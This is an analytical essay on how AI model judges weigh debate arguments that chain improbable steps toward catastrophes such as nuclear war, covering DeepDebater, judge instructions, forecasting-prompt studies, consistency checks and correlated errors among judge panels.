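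A judge also shouldn't keep the probability fixed when an advocate claims a bigger impact, because a bigger impact usually requires more to happen. Suppose the advocate in the subsidy example says that the war would kill all 8 billion people instead of 100 million, and that the chance of a nuclear war growing that large is 1 in 1,000. Extinction by this route would have a probability of 0.0000003 and account for 2,400 expected deaths, far fewer than the 30,000 from the original claim. A judge that kept the probability at 0.0003 would calculate 2.4 million expected deaths. Counting the future generations who would never be born could make extinction the stronger argument, but the verdict would depend heavily on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which nobody can check against experience.

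## How do models judge debates that end in catastrophe?

Model judges seem to decide these debates by comparing how well each side argued, and they show little sign of estimating how likely the catastrophe is. In the most detailed published example, the side that claimed its plan would reduce the risk of extinction lost, and the judge's written decision contains no probabilities. No published study appears to have tested how model judges respond to changes in the length of a causal chain or the size of its impact. The evidence therefore comes from transcripts, researchers' instructions to judges, and tests of how closely judges agree with each other and with people.

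### How policy debaters reach nuclear war

In American policy debate, the affirmative team proposes a plan that fits the set topic and claims advantages for it, and the negative team replies with disadvantages. Both kinds of argument use the four-part format described earlier. If the plan were to cut the subsidy, uniqueness would be evidence that the ally's economy is healthy now, and the link would be evidence that the cut would weaken it. The internal link would run from the weaker economy through the fallen government and the broken alliance to the rival's attack, and the impact would be nuclear war.

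Debaters support each part with a "card", a quotation from a published source under a short summary called a tag. A team can therefore build a chain by quoting authors who never discussed all of it. It can quote an economist for the link, a historian for the internal link and a nuclear strategist for the impact, even if none of them believes that cutting a subsidy leads to war.

The format encourages huge impacts because the judge must weigh one side's harms against the other's. A team that warns of nuclear war can lose much of the argument about probability and still say that its impact is bigger. Codects' *Modeling the Debate Flow*, a blog post about simulating debates in software, describes the impacts as often extreme and lists nuclear war, economic collapse and pandemics. The website Ethos Debate describes a round in which one team wanted to solve a problem with jellyfish and the other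 warned of nuclear war.

The jellyfish team replied that this was highly unlikely. The writer thought the team should also have argued that its plan would end a famine and so make a desperate country less likely to lash out. That would have been a good answer because, as with the grain sale, a plan can lower a risk in one way while raising it in another. A judge that considers only which team described the larger disaster would miss this.

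Codects argues that debaters should spend less time on the size of the impact and more on weak links. In the simulation behind this advice, which multiplies the probabilities along each chain, a 20% shift in one link's probability cut the total expected risk by 60%. In a simple product, cutting one link's probability by 20% lowers the total by only 20%, so the result must depend on other details of the simulation. The advice is still sound, because halving the probability of any one link lowers the expected harm as much as halving the death toll.

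### Judges who treat the impact as proved

Human judges don't always do this arithmetic either. In *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War?* (2001), Cheshier, who directed the debate programme at Georgia State University, discussed debates in which one side defended a right such as privacy and the other warned of war. Cheshier observed that judges often compared the final impact cards as if each side had fully proved its own. They then voted to avoid nuclear war because it was the worst risk they could imagine.

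A judge who does this gives the whole chain a probability of 1. In the subsidy example, the judge would compare 100 million deaths with 10,000, instead of 30,000 expected deaths with 9,000. The war argument wins either way, but its lead grows from about 3:1 to 10,000:1. Reasonable doubt about a single link could then no longer change the verdict. Cheshier was reporting a coach's impression and didn't count how often judges made this mistake.

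Debaters had a famous passage to support such votes. In his 1982 book *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell argued that extinction would cut off every future generation, so the stake is infinite even if the risk is small, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Written as an expected loss, for any probability *p* above zero:

*p* × ∞ = ∞

By this reasoning, the number of steps in a chain doesn't matter unless one of them is impossible. Cheshier rejects the literal reading because it would make a 1% chance of nuclear war as bad as a 99% chance. It would also leave a person unable to decide even which shoe to put on first, because any action might change the risk slightly. He doesn't think Schell meant it literally, since Schell also wrote that preventing extinction doesn't justify every action. The problem disappears if the death toll is finite, although tiny probabilities can still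 dominate a decision, as the debate over fanaticism shows.

Teams defending rights often quoted Daniel Callahan's *The Tyranny of Survival* (1973) in reply. Callahan warned that people have used threats to survival to excuse terrible abuses, including the wartime detention of Japanese Americans. He still thought survival mattered, and wanted people to start by separating real threats from imaginary ones. Cheshier complains that debaters reduced both books to absolute rules, so judges had to choose between slogans.

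### DeepDebater and its three judges

DeepDebater, the debating program introduced earlier, builds its cases in the same way. Roush and colleagues divided the work among teams of agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1 mini. The agents search a database of more than 3 million cards from school and college tournaments, choose the best card for one part of the argument and write a new tag for it. A reviewer agent sends weak work back. Separate workflows produce the uniqueness, link, internal link and impact of each advantage. Roush and colleagues describe no step in which the program estimates how likely the whole chain is.

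In 10 of the 20 simulated rounds, the program attacked a human-written opening case, and its win rate was 90% with Gemini as judge. In the other 10, it defended its own opening case against a human-written attack and won 80%. Roush and colleagues report overall win rates of 85% with Gemini, 80% with Claude and 83% with GPT-4.1 on the same transcripts.

The last figure can't come from 20 single decisions, because 16 wins would be 80% and 17 would be 85%. GPT-4.1 may have judged each debate several times (50 wins in 60 verdicts would round to 83%), but the results section doesn't explain the figure. The reported agreement between Claude and Gemini, a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, can't come from 20 single decisions either. If two judges gave 16 and 17 wins, their kappa would be 0.83 with one disagreement and 0.48 with three, and no number of disagreements would give 0.75.

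Even if the figures are right, 17 wins in 20 is compatible with a true win rate from about 62% to 97%. We also can't tell from the rates whether the judges overweight long chains, because the two sides differed in evidence, writing and rebuttals as well as impacts.

### One chain, from guest workers to global collapse

Roush and colleagues also published a complete round in which the program argued both sides. The topic was whether the United States, Canada and Mexico should form a union like the European Union. The second of the affirmative's three claimed advantages was a causal chain that began with easier labour migration and ended with avoiding a global economic collapse.

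| Part of the chain | The program's claim | What its quoted source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | North American trade deals let goods move freely but not workers, despite labour shortages | Much the same |
| Link | A union would bring guest worker programmes and a shared visa | These policies would help, and wouldn't require open borders like the EU's |
| Internal link | Guest worker programmes match workers to jobs and protect borders | Illegal immigration fell by 95% in the 1950s under an American guest worker programme |
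| Impact | A more resilient economy lowers the risk of a catastrophic collapse | A pandemic could set off a global collapse, but this is "very unlikely" |

The chain has a gap between its last two parts. Fewer illegal border crossings, or even farms with more workers, wouldn't obviously help the world economy survive a pandemic, and the program offered no evidence that they would. The final card was a March 2020 article by the systems ecologist David Korowicz, who called the extreme outcome very unlikely but warned that the danger was growing. The program mentioned the danger in its tag but left out how unlikely he thought the outcome was.

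Some of the exaggeration was already in the database. In another of the affirmative's chains, the impact card's original tag was "Organized crime triggers every extinction scenario". The quoted article describes deaths from fake medicines, environmental damage and armed violence, but not human extinction. The program rewrote the tag but still claimed "extinction-level harms". When five experienced coaches rated how faithfully tags summarised their cards, they gave three of the program's other advantages 4.81 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for three written by people. Those advantages may have been better than the ones in this round, or the coaches may have been used to dramatic tags.

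In its last speech, the negative accepted that the labour shortages were real and argued that ordinary agreements between the three countries could solve them. The affirmative didn't repeat the claim about global collapse in its last speech, but said the plan would reduce "extinction-level threats" to wildlife and the climate.

The judge voted for the negative and gave five reasons:

- The plan went further than the European Union does, so it fell outside the topic.
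- The affirmative had broken a rule of debate by restricting the negative's counterplans (alternative proposals).
- A union would weaken democracy and provoke a political backlash.
- Closer cooperation under existing arrangements could achieve the same benefits.
- The plan would marginalise Indigenous peoples.

In these reasons, the judge never estimated how likely anything was or combined the likelihoods of the links in a chain. It did comment on likelihood when it called some of the affirmative's safeguards "speculative", but it gave the political backlash "decisive weight" without considering its probability. The judge praised the "impressive breadth of harms" in the affirmative's case and didn't mention extinction.

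This judge didn't vote for the biggest impact, but one round is very little evidence. The first reason, that the plan was outside the topic, could have decided the round alone, since such a plan normally loses whatever its benefits. The experiments with misleading labels also suggested that the written reasons may not be what decided the verdict.

Both sides cited the same article about police cooperation in the Balkans, and the judge was right to count it for the negative, because the article recommended working through existing bodies and advised against creating another regional one, at least at first. The judge's second reason is much harder to defend. It accepted the negative's claim that the affirmative's opening case had restricted counterplans, when nothing in that case did. If a judge accepts a false claim that it could have checked against the transcript, it may also accept weak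 causal links in arguments about the outside world.

### Should a judge add what the debaters left out?

Many debate judges try not to intervene, meaning they decide only on the arguments the debaters made. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) gave model judges a strict version of this rule, telling them not to use outside knowledge or introduce their own arguments or evidence.

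There are good reasons for the rule. If a judge decides a debate on an objection that nobody raised, the losing side never had a chance to answer it. Debaters would also have a reason to guess the judge's opinions instead of answering their opponents. A model judge's outside knowledge may also be wrong or politically slanted, and the same error would affect every debate it judges. When researchers use debate to supervise systems that know more than the judge, they want the debaters to supply the knowledge the judge lacks.

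The size of the error depends on how the judge treats a link that nobody answers. Suppose the plan's defenders persuade the judge that the first three steps of the subsidy chain have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but run out of time before answering the last two. If the judge treats those two steps as true, the chain's probability is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, which is 100 times the correct 0.0003, and the expected deaths rise from 30,000 to 3 million.

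The other side is more likely to leave a link unanswered in a longer chain, because it has more links to address in the same number of minutes. Length is also a risk for the advocate, since an opponent who disproves one link defeats the whole chain. But links in political arguments are rarely impossible. Lowering a link's probability from 10% to 5% only halves the expected harm, and a single link that the judge treats as conceded can more than offset that reduction.

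Prasad and Nguyen gave their debaters and judges different rules for dropped arguments. They told the debaters that dropped arguments count as conceded. They told the judges to assess a dropped argument's strength as if the other side had not dropped it, and then consider how much the lack of a response mattered. The judges' rule is much better for causal chain arguments, because judges needn't treat a step with a probability of 0.1 as certain when nobody answers it.

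However, a judge that can't use outside knowledge has to get the 0.1 from the debate itself. If the advocate's card describes how a rival might attack but not how often rivals do, the judge has only a plausible story, and most tested judges give such stories too much weight. Knowing how rarely wars start may be the best protection against overweighting a long chain, but the strict rule forbids the judge from using that knowledge.

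The rest of the instructions wouldn't have filled this gap. The judges had to check whether the links between claims were "clear, direct, and strong", and to be very sceptical when debaters inferred causation from correlation alone. They also had to describe the consequences of each argument "if the argument is true". No instruction covered how likely those consequences were or how to combine several doubtful links. A judge could follow all the instructions and still accept a whole chain because each link seemed fairly strong.

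The judges also gave a confidence from 0 to 100, which Prasad and Nguyen defined as the margin of victory, with 90 or more for a decisive win. A judge could therefore report 95 for a team that warned of nuclear war while thinking the war very improbable. It would be a serious mistake to read that 95 as the judge's estimate of the probability of war.

A judge can follow the rule and still hold advocates to their own evidence. In the North American round, Korowicz's article was part of the record, so a judge could have discounted the collapse without adding outside knowledge. Prasad and Nguyen's instructions would also have let the judge examine the missing step, since they allowed judges to analyse an unstated assumption if the argument clearly depended on it.

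### Agreement between judges, and with people

Model judges often disagree about who won. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between ten models from early 2025 and had a jury of six decide each one: two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek chat model. All six agreed in 23 debates (38%), far more than the 3% expected from coin tosses. In 7 debates the jury split three against three, and the side with the higher total confidence won.

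The side opposing the motion won 72% of the debates, although the researchers had tried to make the motions balanced. Opponents of a change usually warn about what it might cause, so the judges may have been too ready to believe warnings. They may also have expected more proof from the side that wanted the change. Speech order may also have affected the verdicts, because the opposition spoke last in each round of the transcript and model judges are often sensitive to order. The motions covered subjects such as carbon trading and recall elections, so the experiment didn't test how the same judges would treat a chain that ends in extinction. Prasad and Nguyen considered the verdicts too unreliable to support their main findings.

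Those findings were about the debaters, who privately rated their own chances of winning. Their average confidence was 73% before they saw any opposing argument and 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher, so at least one of them was overconfident. A judge should therefore give little weight to how sure an advocate sounds, at least when the advocate is one of these models.

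We know more about how model judges compare with people on single speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues found that the stronger models ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Most of the gap came from speeches that older software had written or assembled, so the lower scores don't necessarily show scepticism about weak arguments. Qwen 72B gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4 out of 5, close to the human ratings. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings.

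The judges rated fluent machine writing much more favorably. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches on the same topics, and five of the best judges all rated them above the human experts' speeches. Two of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, were not made by OpenAI, so a preference for writing from their own company's models can't fully explain the result. GPT-4.1's speeches may have been better, but nobody collected human ratings of them.

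The most common reasons in Llama's explanations of its scores included the speech's coherence and the strength of its arguments. But a coherent causal chain can still have a compound probability of 3 in 10,000. High agreement with people wouldn't show that a model rates such chains correctly, since people tend to overrate them too.

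## Does asking for the probability of each step help?

Asking for the probability of each step should help a judge that identifies doubtful steps but fails to multiply their probabilities, because software can do the multiplication. It helps much less if the judge's probabilities are too high. When researchers told models to split forecasting questions into events and combine the estimates, accuracy didn't clearly change. Most of the evidence comes from short forecasts, dice problems and ordinary grading tasks, and nobody seems to have tested the method on long arguments about catastrophe.

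### A procedure for the judge

The full procedure has six parts:

1. List the steps, including any that the advocate left out.
2. Estimate the probability of each step, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened.
3. Multiply the estimates.
4. Add the probability of reaching the same outcome by other routes.
5. Calculate the same total for a world without the action, and subtract it.
6. Only then weigh the result by the size of the impact.

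In the subsidy example, the probabilities of the five steps multiply to 0.0003. Suppose a nuclear war could also start by unrelated routes with a probability of 0.001, which brings the total probability of war to 0.0013. If the government keeps the subsidy, the ally's economy might weaken anyway, with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The chain's probability is then 0.00012 and the total is 0.00112. Cutting the subsidy therefore raises the probability of war by 0.00018, which means 18,000 expected deaths if the war would kill 100 million people. That is still twice the 9,000 on the vaccination side, but a judge that skipped the subtraction would have counted 130,000.

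The impact comes last so that it can't influence the probability estimates. A judge that has already reached a verdict may adjust the step probabilities to fit it. In the experiments on rationalisation bias, misleading labels had less effect on judges that wrote notes first and couldn't edit them afterwards. Fixing the step probabilities before the verdict might help in the same way.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which provides environments for testing and training forecasting agents, includes similar advice. It tells agents to combine chained probabilities step by step, "never in your head". For events with a historical record, it also gives a formula for the chance of at least one event in the next *t* years, when *k* events happened in the past *n* years:

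probability = 1 − exp(−*kt*/*n*)

If the ally's governments collapsed 3 times in 60 years of economic weakness, the chance of a collapse in the next five such years is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 0.22. The count should cover only years of weakness because the step assumes that the economy has already weakened. The formula doesn't help with the last step of the chain because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. A count that starts after that year gives a probability of exactly zero, which no judge should accept.

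The same advice is to treat the calculated number as one more piece of evidence, since "a guess run through a formula is still a guess." That caution seems right, because when Potash compared models' direct answers with answers calculated from their own estimates, two of the models were often closer to the truth when answering directly. If a judge's direct estimate is far from the product of its step probabilities, the judge should recheck the steps before trusting either number.

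### How a small bias grows

Suppose a chain has ten steps and the correct probability of each is 0.8. The probability of the whole chain is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. A judge that gives each step 0.9 gets 0.35, more than three times the correct value, although none of its estimates looks unreasonable. The same bias would make the answer 1.8 times the correct value for five steps and 10.5 times for twenty.

Errors in different directions matter much less. A judge that gives five of the steps 0.9 and the other five 0.7 gets 0.10, which is almost right. Asking for the probability of each step therefore suits a judge whose errors are scattered, but it magnifies a consistent bias. That bias can also be downward, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. If the judge gives every step 0.7, the product is 0.03, almost four times too low.

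A biased judge's estimate also depends on how finely the advocate divides the argument. A judge that adds 0.1 to every estimate would give 0.74 to a step that should get 0.64. If the advocate split that step into two that should get 0.8 each, the judge would give each 0.9, or 0.81 together.

A judge should give the most attention to the least probable steps. Raising a step's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the product by 12.5%, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product. In the subsidy chain, the least probable steps are the attack and the use of nuclear weapons, for which evidence is also hardest to find.

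### Prompts that ask for decomposition

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions about events in late 2024. It tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models, none of which had training data from that period. One prompt told the models to estimate the probability of each key event and combine the estimates, "considering how probabilities compound". A second study tested longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini.

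They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. The table shows how some of the instructions changed the score compared with simply asking for a forecast.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
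|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Imagine that the event did happen and that it didn't, and explain how | −0.008 |
| Estimate the key events and combine them | +0.007 |
| Break the question into components and combine them | +0.008 |
| Give new odds in case certain related statements are true | +0.023 |
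| Start from a prior probability and update it on each piece of evidence | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only the last two of these effects were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. The two instructions about similar cases showed a statistically significant benefit in a simpler analysis, which ignored that many forecasts shared a question or a model. The result for key events has a margin of error of about ±0.011, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for these models and questions.

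Telling the models to split each question into events hardly changed their average forecast, which was 46.0% with the instruction and 45.3% without it. If the models had been overrating long chains, multiplying the events' probabilities should have lowered the average, but few of the questions involved long chains. One was whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, and dividing that into steps gains little.

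The result for related statements may be poor because the prompt was incomplete. The models had to estimate how likely the event would be if each statement were true, but not how likely each statement was to be true, and they needed both to combine the estimates correctly. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while each model's average across all the prompts in the second study was around 42% to 45%.

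All of these models are much older than the best ones of late 2026. They also did their own arithmetic inside a single answer, so the experiment tested an instruction to break the problem into steps, not the full procedure in which software does the multiplication. Newer models don't always benefit from sensible instructions either. Andrews and Sarkar found that telling GPT-OSS-120B to do its own count of past returns made its probabilities less coherent.

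The Brier score is also a poor measure of accuracy on very unlikely chains. A judge that gave the subsidy chain a probability of 0.0216 instead of 0.0003 would worsen its expected score by less than 0.0005, so even fully correcting that error would not show up in a study like this one.

### Better estimates of single steps

If the steps themselves are too high, the judge needs better estimates, and researchers have tried several ways of getting them. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) splits a forecast by evidence instead of by step. Its method starts with the odds of an event before considering the evidence, then adjusts them for each factor:

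final odds = starting odds × ratio for factor 1 × ratio for factor 2 × …

Each ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen with how likely it would be otherwise. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the event happens. Suppose the odds of an attack start at 1 to 99, and an advocate quotes three articles, each three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming. The odds rise to 27 to 99, a probability of about 21%. If all three articles repeat the same official's remark, they count as one piece of evidence, and the correct probability is about 3%. A judge using this method needs to check for repeated sources, which are common in debate.

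Another approach is to train a model for the task. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, built small models that estimate the probability of a statement given a text. They note that ordinary models tend to repeat a few figures, such as 10% and 75%. If a judge rounds a step's probability up from 2% to 10%, it makes the whole chain five times too probable.

Their models instead spread probability over a scale of up to 100 narrow ranges and report the average. The training data included human ratings, estimates from four larger open models, and pairs of statements where one was known to be more plausible. To combine the larger models' conflicting estimates, Wang and colleagues had another model judge the reasoning behind each one and gave more weight to those with better reasoning.

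The final version, with 14 billion parameters, did better than prompted versions of GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model on 13 of 14 tasks. Some of the gains were small. In picking the more plausible of two cause-and-effect pairs, the trained model was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the better of the two prompted models. That task resembles a single step of a causal chain argument more closely than most of the others.

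These tests mostly checked whether a model ranked statements correctly by probability, but multiplying the steps of a chain requires the probabilities themselves to be accurate. A judge can rank the steps of the subsidy chain perfectly and still give every step too high a probability. Wang and colleagues also used the models' estimates inside larger reasoning systems. The trained model beat both prompted models on four of five tasks there, but the tasks tested common sense and the order of events, not long chains.

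A simpler remedy is to ask about an event and its opposite together. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tested this with dice, where the correct probabilities are known. They asked the small open model Gemma 2 9B about 480 events, such as whether several rolls would add up to more than a certain number. When they asked about each event and its opposite separately and requested only an intuitive answer, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.14 on average. When they asked about both in one prompt and let the model reason first, that difference almost disappeared and the average squared error fell from 0.09 to 0.07.

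The reasoning may have produced some or all of the improvement, because two things changed at once. Coherence alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because when Zhu and colleagues scaled each pair of separate answers to add up to 1, the gap disappeared but the answers became no more accurate.

This remedy might still help with causal chains, because most models on OptimismBench gave too much probability to whichever outcome the question described. Asking how likely the rival is to attack and how likely it is to hold back makes the judge consider both outcomes. But rescaling the two probabilities so they sum to 1 can leave much of the error in place. If the correct probability of an attack is 0.1, and the judge gives 0.15 for attack and 0.95 for restraint, rescaling lowers the attack figure only to 0.136.

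### Making related forecasts agree

A judge's answers about a whole chain, its steps and a shorter version of it should be consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten such checks and applies them to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Two of them use the chain rule of probability, one for two events and the other for three.

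Forecasters that did well on the checks also tended to be more accurate. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more consistent would also make it more accurate. They asked a model related questions and used a program to adjust its answers until they agreed. The answers improved on the checks that the program targeted, but not on other checks, and the forecasts became no more accurate. A good model may be both consistent and accurate because it has more knowledge, and making its answers agree afterwards doesn't add any.

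Their measure of inconsistency is more sensitive near 0 and 1 than a simple difference, but it could still miss large errors on improbable chains. If a judge gives nuclear war a probability of 0.0003 and no nuclear war 0.9977, the second answer implies a probability of war almost eight times the first. The pair scores only about 0.0009, far below the 0.01 that counts as a failure.

We also can't tell from an inconsistency which answer to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40 and by at least 5% at 0.50. Moving both to 0.45 removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the true figures are 0.50 and 0.40, but if they are 0.40 and 0.30, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

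Yuan and colleagues thought the reasoning behind each forecast could show which one to trust. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast real events, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to write related questions. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the related forecasts and their reasoning and produce revised probabilities. They rewarded it for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

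On 1,587 new questions from mid-2026, this trained model cut inconsistency by 82% to 90%, depending on the type of inconsistency, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares it with some alternatives. A nesting error means rating a narrow event as more likely than a broader one that includes it.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in nesting errors |
|---|---|---|
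| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |
| Trained without seeing the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the numbers agree | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the forecasts and the rules | +4.0% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the forecasts and the reasoning | −5.8% | −2% |

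When given the rules, untrained GPT-5.1 followed them perfectly, but its forecasts got worse. When given the reasoning instead, it became more accurate, but nearly all the nesting errors remained. The trained model did well on both accuracy and consistency, but its accuracy doesn't seem to come from consistency, because removing the reward for consistency didn't significantly change the Brier score. Learning from real outcomes and reading the reasoning apparently mattered more.

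Applying this training to causal chain arguments would take further work, because Yuan and colleagues covered only opposites, complete sets of alternatives, and nested events. They had no rule linking the probability of a chain to the probabilities of its steps, and a judge can obey the nesting rule while greatly overestimating the probability of a long chain. The product rule from Paleka and colleagues would be a sensible addition. The training also needs many questions with known outcomes, which exist for elections and share prices but not for nuclear wars.

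### Errors that judges share

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses on 1,133 pairs with trusted answers. The ten consisted of five small open models, each with two different prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

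*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

So the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never provide more information than about five independent ones. Using some models for more than one judge doesn't explain the result, since on these pairs judges built on the same model shared no more errors than judges built on different models.

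Better judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Adding weak judges can make a panel more varied but less accurate. A panel of six leading models and the five open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

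*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had earlier found a similar problem. It tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another. Because the models shared errors, their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

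Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. If 55 of the 100 people choose one reading, nine models that choose the other aren't necessarily wrong.

Neither experiment asked judges for probabilities, but the lesson applies to them too. If every judge gives each of the ten steps a probability of 0.9 when the correct value is 0.8, a panel of a hundred will agree on 0.35 for the whole chain instead of 0.11, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look well supported.

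A panel that estimates each step also has to decide whether to average before or after multiplying. Suppose one judge thinks the rival is aggressive and gives two steps 0.9 each, while another thinks it is cautious and gives them 0.1 each. Averaging each step and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Multiplying each judge's steps first gives 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41. If the two judges are equally likely to be right about the rival, 0.41 is the correct answer, because an aggressive rival makes both steps likely and averaging each step first ignores that connection.

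### Which remedy fits which error?

The table shows which of the three errors each remedy could correct. Most entries are inferences from how the remedies work, because no study has tried them on causal chain arguments.

| Remedy | Steps set too high | Steps not multiplied | Probability ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each step and multiply in software | No, and the bias compounds | Yes | Only if the verdict uses the result |
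| Start from how often similar events happen | Partly, where records exist | No | No |
| Use a model trained to estimate probabilities | Possibly | No | No |
| Ask about each step and its opposite together | Partly | No | No |
| Reconcile related forecasts | Possibly, after training on outcomes | Only with a product rule | No |
| Use a panel of judges | Only errors the judges don't share | Only errors the judges don't share | Only errors the judges don't share |

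Multiplying the steps' probabilities in software is the simplest of these to justify. If a judge averages the steps in the subsidy chain, multiplying them instead would lower its estimate from 0.24 to 0.0003 and require no extra knowledge of the world. But it gives advocates a reason to state fewer steps, since each one they mention lowers the product. The judge or another model therefore has to look for missing steps before the judge estimates anything. In the North American debate, for example, the step from guest workers to an economy that could survive a pandemic would need to be added.

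Inflated steps are harder to fix, and a combination of remedies seems more promising than any single one. A judge could start from historical frequencies where they exist and consider why each step might not happen. For steps with no useful record, it could calculate with a range of probabilities. If the last two steps of the subsidy chain could each be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.2, the compound probability ranges from 0.000027 to 0.0012, and expected deaths from 2,700 to 120,000. That range includes the 9,000 on the other side, so the judge can't tell from these estimates which argument should win.

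A judge can complete every step correctly, then ignore the probabilities and vote for the argument that ends in nuclear war. To prevent this, the software would have to choose the verdict as well, for example by comparing expected deaths. But whoever sets that rule also decides how much a tiny chance of an enormous disaster should count, which philosophers dispute in the debate over fanaticism.
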